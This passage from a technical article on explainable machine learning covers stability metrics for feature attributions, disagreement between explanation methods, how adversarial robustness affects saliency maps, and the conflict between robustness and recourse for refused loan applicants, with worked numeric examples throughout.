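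In the worst cases, an explanation can change greatly when the input barely changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff that a network labelled correctly with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the saliency maps looked very different.

### Dividing by the change in the output

The ratio above relies on the model treating similar inputs similarly, which it may not do. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends inputs with a value of 2.99 down one branch and inputs with 3.01 down another. The two branches may use entirely different features, in which case a correct explanation has to change between them.

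Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. They define relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS) as follows, taking the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted label:

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\,\varepsilon_{\min}\right)}\qquad
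\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\,\varepsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here h(x) stands for the logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. A third version divides by the relative change in one of the network's internal layers.

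The numerator combines the relative changes in the attributions. In the loan example, the attribution for length falls by 17% and the one for credit history doubles, which gives √(0.17² + 0² + 1²) = 1.01. Almost all of this comes from credit history, the least important feature.

The denominator of ROS causes a more serious problem, which is easier to see with the plain distance of 0.14. Here are three models that start with the same attributions and receive the same small change in the input:

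| Model | Attributions after the change | Change in explanation | Change in output | Explanation change ÷ output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 14 |
| B | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| C | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 7.1 |

Model A's explanation changes no more than model B's, but A's score is ten times worse because its output barely changes. Even model C, whose most and least important features swap places, scores better than A. This kind of metric puts robust models at a disadvantage, so evaluators comparing robust and ordinary models should report the change in the explanation and the change in the output separately.

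The units of the output matter too. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) uses probabilities instead of logits. When a logit rises from 4 to 5, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A change of 0.14 in the explanation then gives a score of 0.14 with logits and 12.5 with probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including a random control, on three datasets, one of which was German Credit. They took 100 cases from each dataset and changed each case 50 times. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, did best on the output and internal-layer versions of the stability measure.

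### A constant explanation gets a perfect score

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible sensitivity score. A lender could send every refused applicant the attributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and score a perfect 0 on all the metrics above. The explanation would also stay the same after any retraining, and it would match a second method that always produced the same numbers.

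Testing for stability can therefore rule out an explanation but can't show that it is good. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, makes stability the first of four checks, followed by plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness.

An evaluator can detect constant explanations by measuring the typical distance between explanations of unrelated cases, which is zero when the explanation is constant. A shift of 0.14 after a small correction is modest if the explanations of two random applicants are typically 0.7 apart. If they are typically 0.15 apart, the correction changes the explanation about as much as switching to another random applicant would.

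### Whether the model or the method is unstable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used LIME and SHAP to explain two classifiers on the same kind of artificial data. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between nearby inputs for a neural network. Since the methods were the same, the difference came from the models. Khan and colleagues support this with theory and experiments in which explanations are more stable for models whose outputs change smoothly around an input.

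An evaluator can isolate how much of the instability comes from the explanation method by applying it to a model whose workings are known. For example, the gradient of a linear credit score is the same for every applicant, so any variation in an estimate of that gradient comes from the method.

When a model is unstable, whether its explanations should be stable depends on their purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that affects the result for one photograph but not the next. A scientist using the model to learn about a disease needs the features the model relies on consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue explanations for the scientist may have to be even more stable than the model.

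### Repeating the method and changing its settings

Some methods give different answers for the same model and input because they sample at random. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each of several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. They estimated the distribution of each feature's attributions and calculated how separate each pair of distributions was, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They then counted how many of the top features were all clearly separate from one another.

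Suppose two features have average attributions of 0.30 and 0.20, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their separation is 0.81, and about 8% of runs would rank them in the wrong order. If the averages are instead 0.30 and 0.28, the separation falls to 0.27 and 39% of runs would rank them in the wrong order. An explanation that ranks these two features implies a difference that another run might reverse.

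With a random forest, SHAP had at least as many reliably ordered features as LIME in 74% of cases on the heart disease data and in 96% to 100% on the other three datasets. DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, sometimes did little better than random numbers. On two datasets SHAP gave nearly identical values every time, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large number of samples. Values this consistent can still be unfaithful, since a poor choice of baseline would produce the same poor values in all 50 runs.

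The choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. Take the model f = 3a + 2b and an applicant with a = 1 and b = 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 3 for a and 4 for b. With a baseline of (0, 1), it gives 3 and 2. Both are correct because each compares the applicant with a different reference case, but a reader who sees only one ranking won't know the other exists.

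A developer can also improve a stability score by adjusting a setting. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Doubling σ halves this limit without changing the model, but heavy smoothing can hide what the model does. Evaluators should therefore fix the settings before they compare methods, and publish those settings.

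### Retraining the model

Credit data often contain features that carry much of the same information, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it can't be faithful to both unless it declares a tie, and then it isn't complete.

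In a survey of 77 public datasets, feature-importance rankings were unstable in 68%. The experiments varied the split between training and test data along with the random start, which may make the effect of retraining look larger than it is. The rankings also describe a feature's importance over a whole dataset, not for one applicant.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to under 1%. But the average describes the group of models, and a lender that uses only one of them must still give the applicant the reasons for that model's decision.

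Coarser explanations may change less when a model is retrained. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) trained neural networks for planning delivery routes from four random starts. Any two runs agreed on the most important location only about half the time. For one type of network, they agreed on the most important family of features 95% to 99% of the time, but for some other types agreement fell to about 63%.

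Further training can also change an explanation without changing the predicted label. Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps from an early and a late stage of training, using only the 2,430 X-rays that all three of their networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes could not have caused any change. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 cases, the early and late heatmaps overlapped by 72% with LayerCAM and by 40% with Grad-CAM++. For DenseNet201, the overlap across all diseases was about 70% with either method.

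Stability across training runs still has value despite these results, since it was the only metric that agreed well with medical evidence in the study of brain scans. But an evaluator should check whether the data contain interchangeable features before blaming the explanation method for a reversed ranking.

### Comparing two heatmaps

For images, evaluators often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge picture quality. For two heatmaps a and b it is:

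$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σ_ab the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Software usually calculates the SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Identical maps score 1. If one map is twice as bright as the other, each of the formula's two factors is about 0.8 and the SSIM is about 0.64, even though the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps. Maps therefore need a common scale before the comparison.

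Pixel measures also don't account for what the pixels show. Suppose a heatmap has one bright square of 10 by 10 pixels, each with a value of 1, and every other pixel is 0. If the square moves sideways by its own width, the Euclidean distance between the old and new maps is √200 ≈ 14.1. The distance is the same if the square moves to the opposite corner. It is also the same whether the short move leaves the highlight on the same tumour or shifts it from the lung to a label that the hospital printed on the film.

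Lago and colleagues changed the radiation dose and the rotation of synthetic mammograms. The model's accuracy held steady, but SSIM, squared error and overlap fluctuated. An evaluator who rotates a scan has to rotate the heatmap back before making the comparison, or an explanation that correctly followed the lesion will look unstable.

### Medical images under noise and attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested explanations under natural and adversarial corruption, using public datasets of skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They paired four convolutional networks with eight explanation methods each, and four transformers with two each, for a total of 40 combinations. They tested every combination under attack and under three kinds of natural corruption, which gave 40 adversarial and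 120 natural configurations per dataset.

The attack searched for a faint change, at most 2/255 per pixel, that made the most important pixels seem less important without changing the label. The natural corruptions were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. Besides SSIM and Euclidean distance, the researchers used a new agreement score, which blurs both maps slightly and compares how each distributes importance over the image. A score of 1 means the maps are identical.

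These are the results for one network, ResNet50, on skin photographs:

| Corruption | Model accuracy | Grad-CAM++: agreement / SSIM / distance | SmoothGrad: agreement / SSIM / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 91% | 0.62 / 0.53 / 50.1 | 0.78 / 0.62 / 9.5 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.94 / 0.95 / 9.3 | 0.77 / 0.62 / 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.83 / 0.78 / 25.9 | 0.77 / 0.61 / 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.83 / 0.78 / 25.3 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 9.6 |

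Grad-CAM++ was more stable than SmoothGrad under lower contrast but less stable under attack, so a test with only natural noise would have missed this weakness. Under compression and speckle noise, the ranking depends on the metric. Grad-CAM++ had better agreement and SSIM, while SmoothGrad had a much smaller distance. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ highlights broad regions, so a modest change affects many pixels.

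SmoothGrad's scores hardly vary between the four rows, even though an attack is very different from a loss of contrast. The method's random noise may be responsible, since two SmoothGrad maps of the same unchanged photograph can also differ. Running SmoothGrad twice on clean images would show how much of the apparent instability comes from the noise.

Transformers showed a similar split. AttnLRP was generally more stable under attack than LibraGrad. But for a standard vision transformer on compressed skin photographs, AttnLRP had a lower agreement score (0.59 against 0.79) and a higher SSIM (0.76 against 0.42).

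Repetto and colleagues conclude that current methods are highly sensitive to both kinds of corruption. The results of the attack support this well because the attack kept the label fixed. The evidence from compression and speckle noise is weaker because the researchers included all test images, even those whose label changed. In the table, accuracy fell from 91% to 77% with compression and 73% with speckle noise, so at least 14% and 18% of the images received a new label, and a faithful heatmap should change when the label does. Lowering the contrast is the fairer natural test because it barely affected accuracy. In that test, the SSIM of Grad-CAM++ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 for three of the four convolutional networks, but it was 0.58 for the fourth.

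The new agreement score only partly solves the problem of pixel comparisons. It blurs each map over a window of 3 by 3 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide. If each map had a single bright pixel and the two were three columns apart, the score would be 0, the same as if they were in opposite corners.

Research on deliberately manipulating explanations goes back to the late 2010s. Repetto and colleagues credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with first showing that a barely visible change to an image can greatly alter its explanation. Others then made heatmaps match a picture of their choice, changed the label while keeping the heatmap the same, or altered the model instead of the image. The main danger is that a model relying on irrelevant or biased features could pass an audit because its heatmaps look medically sensible.

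### Agreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

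Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into metrics. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also have the same position in both. If one method ranks loan length first and balance second, and another reverses them, feature agreement for the top two is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Some agreement is expected by chance, and with only three features, two random rankings share two thirds of their top two on average.

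In a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed that people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way, and finally how large each method's approximation error is. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that when two features are correlated, methods that treat absent features differently can disagree about a feature even if the model uses it in the simplest linear way.

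Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement between explanation methods is nevertheless a condition of trust. Nobody knows the true explanation of a neural network's output, so there is nothing to check a method's explanation against. When scientists lack such a check, they often use several methods with different weaknesses, because a result that all of them produce is unlikely to be an artefact of one. Likewise, if SHAP, LIME and a saliency map pick out the same features, that is evidence that the explanation is not an artefact of one method. If they conflict, a person has no good reason to believe any one of them.

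The methods may all agree and still be wrong. Schuster and Boge accept this and add two requirements. First, each method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Second, the methods must stop agreeing when they explain clearly different models or predictions. This would exclude constant explanations, and heatmaps that look the same after someone randomises the network's weights.

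It would not exclude methods that respond to the model but miss the same features. If a 48-month loan is so long that the gradient for length is close to zero, SmoothGrad's average over slightly longer and shorter loans is also close to zero. Both methods are stable and give different results for other models, but they miss the feature that caused the refusal. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly the two are correlated.

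Their condition may also be too strict. They require methods with the same goal, such as explaining a single decision, to agree, but SHAP and a gradient share that goal and measure different quantities. Elangovan and Ting accept that such methods need not agree, and ask only that researchers test stability with at least two methods or limit their claims to the method they used.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods make different assumptions, and weaker when a developer has optimised for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanations a training objective, so explanations of a model trained this way agree partly because of the training. In the loan example, a deletion test would reveal the mistake that the gradient and SmoothGrad share, because replacing the 48 months with a typical length of 18 would sharply lower the predicted risk.

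## When a more robust model gives clearer explanations

Explanations are sometimes unstable because of the model rather than the explanation method, so a developer can try to improve them by changing the model. This seems to work for images, where adversarial training often makes a model's saliency maps clearer as well as making the model more robust.

### Cleaner gradients in robust image models

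The plain gradient of an ordinary image network usually looks like scattered noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first observing, in 2018, that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look much more meaningful to people. Saliency maps made from these gradients show outlines and other structures from the photograph. Researchers now call them *perceptually aligned gradients*.

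The effect also appears when software uses the gradient to alter a photograph, repeatedly adjusting every pixel in the direction that raises the score for another class, such as "dog". An ordinary network's gradient just makes the photograph grainy, while an adversarially trained network's gradient makes it resemble a dog. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which suggests that the cause is robustness in general rather than adversarial training specifically.

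A network doesn't have to be very robust to show the effect. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports aligned gradients in networks trained with small perturbation budgets. These networks had little robustness but were about as accurate as ordinary networks on unchanged images. A developer who only wants clearer maps may therefore avoid much of the usual loss of clean accuracy. Training for more robustness may not keep improving the maps. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which have different effects on alignment and accuracy.

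### Why robustness and alignment coincide in a linear model

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) explains the link with a linear model. The model's score is w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, with no constant (bias term) added. The model chooses a class by the score's sign.

To flip the decision, a change e must cancel the whole score, so w·e has to be as large as w·x and opposite in sign. The shortest change that does this runs parallel to w, and its length is

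$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}$$

This is the distance from x to the decision boundary, which measures how robust the model is at x. But w is also the gradient of the model, so the same formula measures how closely the input and the gradient point in the same direction. It equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring the sign. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the *alignment*. Here are three models applied to the input x = (2, 1), which has a length of 2.24:

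| Weights, which are also the gradient | Score | Length of the weights | Distance to the boundary, which is also the alignment | Angle between input and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 27° |
| (3, −4) | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 80° |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0° |

The first two models give this input the same score, but flipping the second model's prediction takes a change one fifth as large. The third model has the largest distance possible for this input because its gradient points in the same direction as the input.

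A bias term breaks this equality. Adding 10 to the second model's score raises it from 2 to 12 and the distance to the boundary from 0.4 to 12/5 = 2.4. The gradient is still (3, −4), so the alignment stays at 0.4. The model is now six times as robust at this input, but its saliency map is no better. For a bias b, the distance can exceed the alignment by up to |b|/‖w‖, which is 2 here.

Neural networks are not linear and have many bias terms, so Etmann and colleagues tested how well the link holds for them. They made networks more robust by penalising large gradients during training, and varied the strength of the penalty. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and seven versions of ResNet-50, a larger network, on ImageNet. On both datasets, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, although alignment eventually levelled off on MNIST.

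The link was much weaker for individual images. In the digit networks, images further from the boundary also had better-aligned gradients, but the ImageNet networks showed no visible correlation, which the researchers attribute to these networks being much less linear. A robust network may therefore have clearer maps on the whole, but a photograph that is hard to attack will not necessarily have a clear map.

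### Why the maps become sparse

The saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are also sparse, with values near zero for most pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026).

In a linear model, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change every feature by ε, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Adversarial training has to keep the score high despite this attack, so it acts like a penalty on the ℓ1 norm, a kind of penalty statisticians have long used to make models drop features.

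For example, two models can give the input (2, 1) a score of 6 in different ways:

| Weights | ℓ1 norm | Distance to the boundary under ℓ∞ | ℓ2 norm | Distance to the boundary under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (2.4, 1.2) | 3.6 | 1.67 | 2.68 | 2.24 |

The first model is more robust against ℓ∞ attacks, and its gradient is zero for one of the two features. The second is more robust against ℓ2 attacks, and its gradient is proportional to the input. So the choice of threat model can affect how the explanation looks. A real model has to fit many inputs at once, so its gradient won't follow either pattern exactly.

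Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer. As the training data and the number of neurons grow and the budget shrinks, training approaches a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors. Among these classifiers, training favours one with low complexity and a small average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The proof covers two-class problems and a close variant of standard adversarial training, but not deep networks.

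The researchers' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest that deep networks behave similarly. Training with larger budgets produced gradients with a lower ℓ1 norm and more values near zero, and even small budgets that barely affected clean accuracy had this effect. The count of values below a fixed threshold would also rise if every value shrank by the same factor, but Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the gradient's overall size, rose too. It did not rise when the researchers trained with ℓ2 attacks, which fits the explanation.

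Sparsity can also be a drawback. According to the theory, the gradient tends to be zero everywhere for many inputs far from the decision boundary, so a user would see a blank map for the clearest cases. The gradient for the 48-month loan had the same problem.

### Do robust fracture detectors highlight the fracture?

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) tested whether robust networks give doctors more sensible maps. They took five robust networks and one ordinary network, all trained on ImageNet, and replaced the last layer of each. They trained only this new layer on 9,246 X-rays to distinguish broken bones from healthy ones. They then measured accuracy on 506 other X-rays before and after a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

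To evaluate the maps, the researchers had orthopaedic surgeons mark the areas that mattered for the diagnosis on 69 X-rays of fractures. *Coverage* is the share of the marked points that fall within the top 5% of a map's pixels, so a random map would score about 5%. The table gives coverage for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank image.

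| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Coverage, gradient | Coverage, Integrated Gradients | Coverage, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 23.2% | 12.2% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 20.6% | 18.0% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% | 31.6% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
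| Standard (not robust) | 93.5% | 0% | 10.4% | 3.6% | – |

The ordinary network had both the lowest accuracy under attack and the lowest coverage. Najafi and colleagues say their findings "prove" that robust models give explanations more in line with clinically meaningful areas, but the evidence is too weak for that. The rank correlation between accuracy under attack and gradient coverage is 0.66. With only six models, it would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Without the ordinary network, the correlation drops to 0.40, and the model with the best coverage is only the fourth most robust.

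The size of the correlation also depends on the explanation method. Among the five robust networks, the correlation is 0.70 with Integrated Gradients and 0.30 with DeepLIFT. For the same Swin model, coverage falls by more than half when DeepLIFT replaces the gradient.

The networks differed in architecture as well as robustness. The ordinary one was an older design and the least accurate on unchanged X-rays, so its maps might have missed the fractures because it was worse at detecting them. All six networks had also learned their features from everyday photographs, and only the last layer had been trained on X-rays. Networks trained fully on X-rays might behave differently. A fairer test would train one architecture on the same X-rays with and without adversarial training.

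The study has only 69 marked images, and the paper gives the number of surgeons who marked them as one in the abstract and two in the main text. More importantly, coverage measures plausibility, so if a network relied on plaster casts, a map that showed this faithfully would score badly. The surgeons looked at maps for ten images and agreed that the more robust models concentrated more on the fracture, but the study did not test whether the maps helped them find fractures or notice the model's mistakes.

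### Predicting the parts of a robust network

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. It tested people's understanding instead of asking for their opinion, and it focused on single *units*, the channels inside a network that respond to particular visual features, such as feathers.

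Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. This is a kind of forward simulation in which people predict the behavior of one part of the network instead of its final output. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units in each network, with 30 people per unit. Some participants saw real photographs as examples, and others saw synthetic images generated by following the gradient to increase the unit's activity.

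With synthetic images, people predicted the robust ResNet-50 significantly better than the ordinary one, and significantly better than every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, the oldest design in the study. This is the best evidence in this section that robustness can help people predict something about a network. It also fits the theory, because synthetic images made with cleaner gradients should be easier to understand.

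Real photographs still helped people far more than synthetic images did, even for the robust network. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time across the nine networks in the study, and most differences between networks were not significant. A person who can look at photographs may therefore gain little from the robust network's better synthetic images.

The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, since the two photographs to choose between came from the extremes of the unit's activity. When they used slightly less extreme photographs with the ordinary ResNet-50, people who had seen synthetic images did little better than chance. The researchers did not repeat this harder test with the robust network, so it might not keep its advantage on it. The experiment also can't show whether people would be better at predicting the network's classifications or catching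 its errors.

### Does training for better explanations make a model robust?

If robustness and clear gradients support each other, training a network to have clear gradients should also make it more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by giving the network a target map m for each training image. With g as the network's gradient for the correct class, they minimised

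$$\text{classification loss}-\lambda_d\cos(g,m)+\lambda_m\|g\|$$

The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target map, and the third penalises large gradients. The numbers λ_d and λ_m set the strength of each. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, with SmoothGrad applied to make them clearer. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for one group of networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

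| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradients only | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Target maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Target maps from a robust network, with the pixels scrambled | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Target maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Training with the robust network's maps raised accuracy under attack by 46 points. Training with scrambled maps, in which people cannot recognise anything, still raised it by 28 points. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on the maps being interpretable, and probably came from the penalty on large gradients.

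The intact maps added another 17 points, but this might not be due to their clarity. They came from a network that was already robust, so they may only have passed on information about which features it used. Maps made in the same way from an ordinary network worked no better than scrambled ones. Noack and colleagues argue that this transfer doesn't explain the whole gain, because the SmoothGrad maps led to higher accuracy under attack than plain gradients from the same robust network (46.6% against 39.9%). However, SmoothGrad's averaging may have captured more information about how the robust network behaves.

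Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also trained networks directly to have aligned gradients. They report that the networks were significantly robust across several datasets and architectures, and more robust when the gradients were better aligned. Adding their method to existing forms of adversarial training improved robustness further.

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks for a different property, stable explanations. They used class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the values in a class's map add up to its score, so the score can't change unless the values change by at least as much in total.

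Imagine that a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish". An attack succeeds only if "fish" overtakes "monkey", so the two scores together must move by at least 6. The two maps must then also change by a total of at least 6, or 3 each on average. In general, for an image x with the true class y and the wrong class y′, the average change D in the two maps satisfies

$$D\ge\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

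If no allowed perturbation can change the maps this much, no attack within the budget can make the network choose y′ over y. A stable explanation of this kind therefore guarantees a robust prediction. A stable gradient doesn't, because its values don't add up to the score. The score can change while the gradient stays the same, as in the fragile linear model from the first section. The guarantee also requires both maps to be stable. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, training for stability in only the true class's map gave 12.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 79% when the training also covered the other classes.

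On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the two versions of this method kept 27% and 29% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training kept 17%. This shows that training for stable maps can make a network more robust, but both versions also search for harmful perturbations during training, as adversarial training does. The result does not show that the method is better than adversarial training in general. The comparison used only 200 test images, and Mądry and colleagues had already reached 46% with adversarial training at the same budget in 2017, using a different training setup. Neither version of the method rewards maps for being easy to understand.

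### A clear map may not be faithful or useful

An explanation can resemble the image without containing any information about the model. A copy of the image would get the best possible score on Etmann and colleagues' measure, but it would not show a doctor which part of an X-ray affected the model's prediction. The edge detector in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, because its output did not depend on the model.

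A faithful map can also have low alignment. Noack and colleagues show maps of handwritten digits that mark where adding a stroke would change the classification, such as the strokes that would turn a 3 into a 6. Those places are blank, with pixel values of zero, so highlighting them adds nothing to the product of image and gradient and lowers the alignment. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

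The gradient accurately measures how a model responds to very small changes in its input, whether or not the model is robust. When adversarial training makes the gradient cleaner, it does so by changing the model. An ordinary network's noisy map may accurately reflect its reliance on patterns people can't see. If a developer kept the ordinary network in use but showed people maps from a robust version, the maps would be clearer but would explain a different model from the one in use.

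The benefit is also limited to certain explanation methods. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, 2022) compared 12 ImageNet networks using nine attribution methods. The robust networks scored higher with methods based on plain gradients, but not with the Grad-CAM family or with methods that cover parts of the image. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods overall, so a developer who already uses it may not get better explanations from a robust network.

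Nourelahi also found that deletion scores favour robust networks and insertion scores favour ordinary ones, because both depend on the network's confidence. Suppose two heatmaps rank the pixels equally well, and deletion lowers an ordinary network's confidence steadily from 0.9 to 0 and a robust network's from 0.5 to 0. The areas under the curves are 0.45 and 0.25. A smaller area is better for deletion, so the robust network appears to have the better explanation. If insertion raises the confidence back along the same lines, the areas are the same, but a larger area is better for insertion, so the ordinary network's explanation appears better. Dividing each curve by the network's confidence on the full image makes every area 0.5 and removes this difference.

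The fracture study and the unit experiment don't show whether cleaner maps help people make better decisions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which compares three ways of training a network, had 65 graduate students rate whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. These ratings measure how convincing the maps are, so they can't show whether the maps improve decisions either.

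### Data other than images

The case that more robust models give clearer explanations is weaker outside image classification. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* attributes this to a mismatch between the features that adversarial training favours and the patterns people can perceive. In photographs the two often overlap, since people also recognise objects by shapes and outlines that survive faint noise. Other kinds of data may lack this overlap.

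Alignment has little meaning for a loan application because it depends on the units of the inputs. The linear credit score from the first section added 0.03 for each month of the loan and subtracted 0.05 for each hundred marks in the account. For a 48-month loan and a balance of 150 marks, the cosine between the input and the gradient is 0.49. If the lender records the length in years and adjusts the weight to match, the cosine rises to 0.88. The model makes the same decision for the same applicant, so the explanation has not improved. Etmann and colleagues note a similar problem with images, where alignment depends on the colour space and on how the software scales the pixels.

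The argument about sparsity applies to any kind of data, and a shorter list of reasons could be easier for an applicant to read. But when features carry the same information, an ℓ1 penalty does not determine which of them appear on the list. If income and debt-to-income ratio were perfect substitutes on the same scale, weights of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) would give every applicant the same score and have the same ℓ1 norm. All three models would be equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but the reason given for a refusal would be income in the first, debt-to-income ratio in the second, and both in the third.

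## When a more robust model gives less useful advice

Robustness and usefulness conflict most directly over recourse. A refused applicant wants to know the smallest change that would get the loan approved, but making a model robust is meant to stop small changes from flipping its decisions.

Researchers judge recourse mainly by its cost and validity. *Cost* is the effort of following the advice, which they usually approximate by the distance between the original application and the altered one. *Validity* is how often following the advice leads to approval. Distance doesn't fully reflect effort, since a shorter loan may be easy for one applicant to manage and hard for another. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, distance also did not reliably predict how people rated counterfactuals.

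### One distance, two meanings

Suppose a linear model with weights (3, 4) approves any applicant who scores at least 0, and it gives one applicant a score of −3. The weight vector has length 5, so the nearest approved application is 3/5 = 0.6 away. To reach it, the applicant has to raise the first feature by 0.36 and the second by 0.48, which adds 1.08 + 1.92 = 3 to the score.

That 0.6 is the model's margin of robustness for this applicant, because no shorter change can flip the refusal. It is also the length of the shortest change that recourse advice can recommend and still work. If a developer makes the model robust at this point to every change up to a length of 1.0, no advice that recommends a shorter change can work. A model with the weights (1.8, 2.4) and the same score of −3 would have a margin of exactly 1.0, since its weights have a length of 3.

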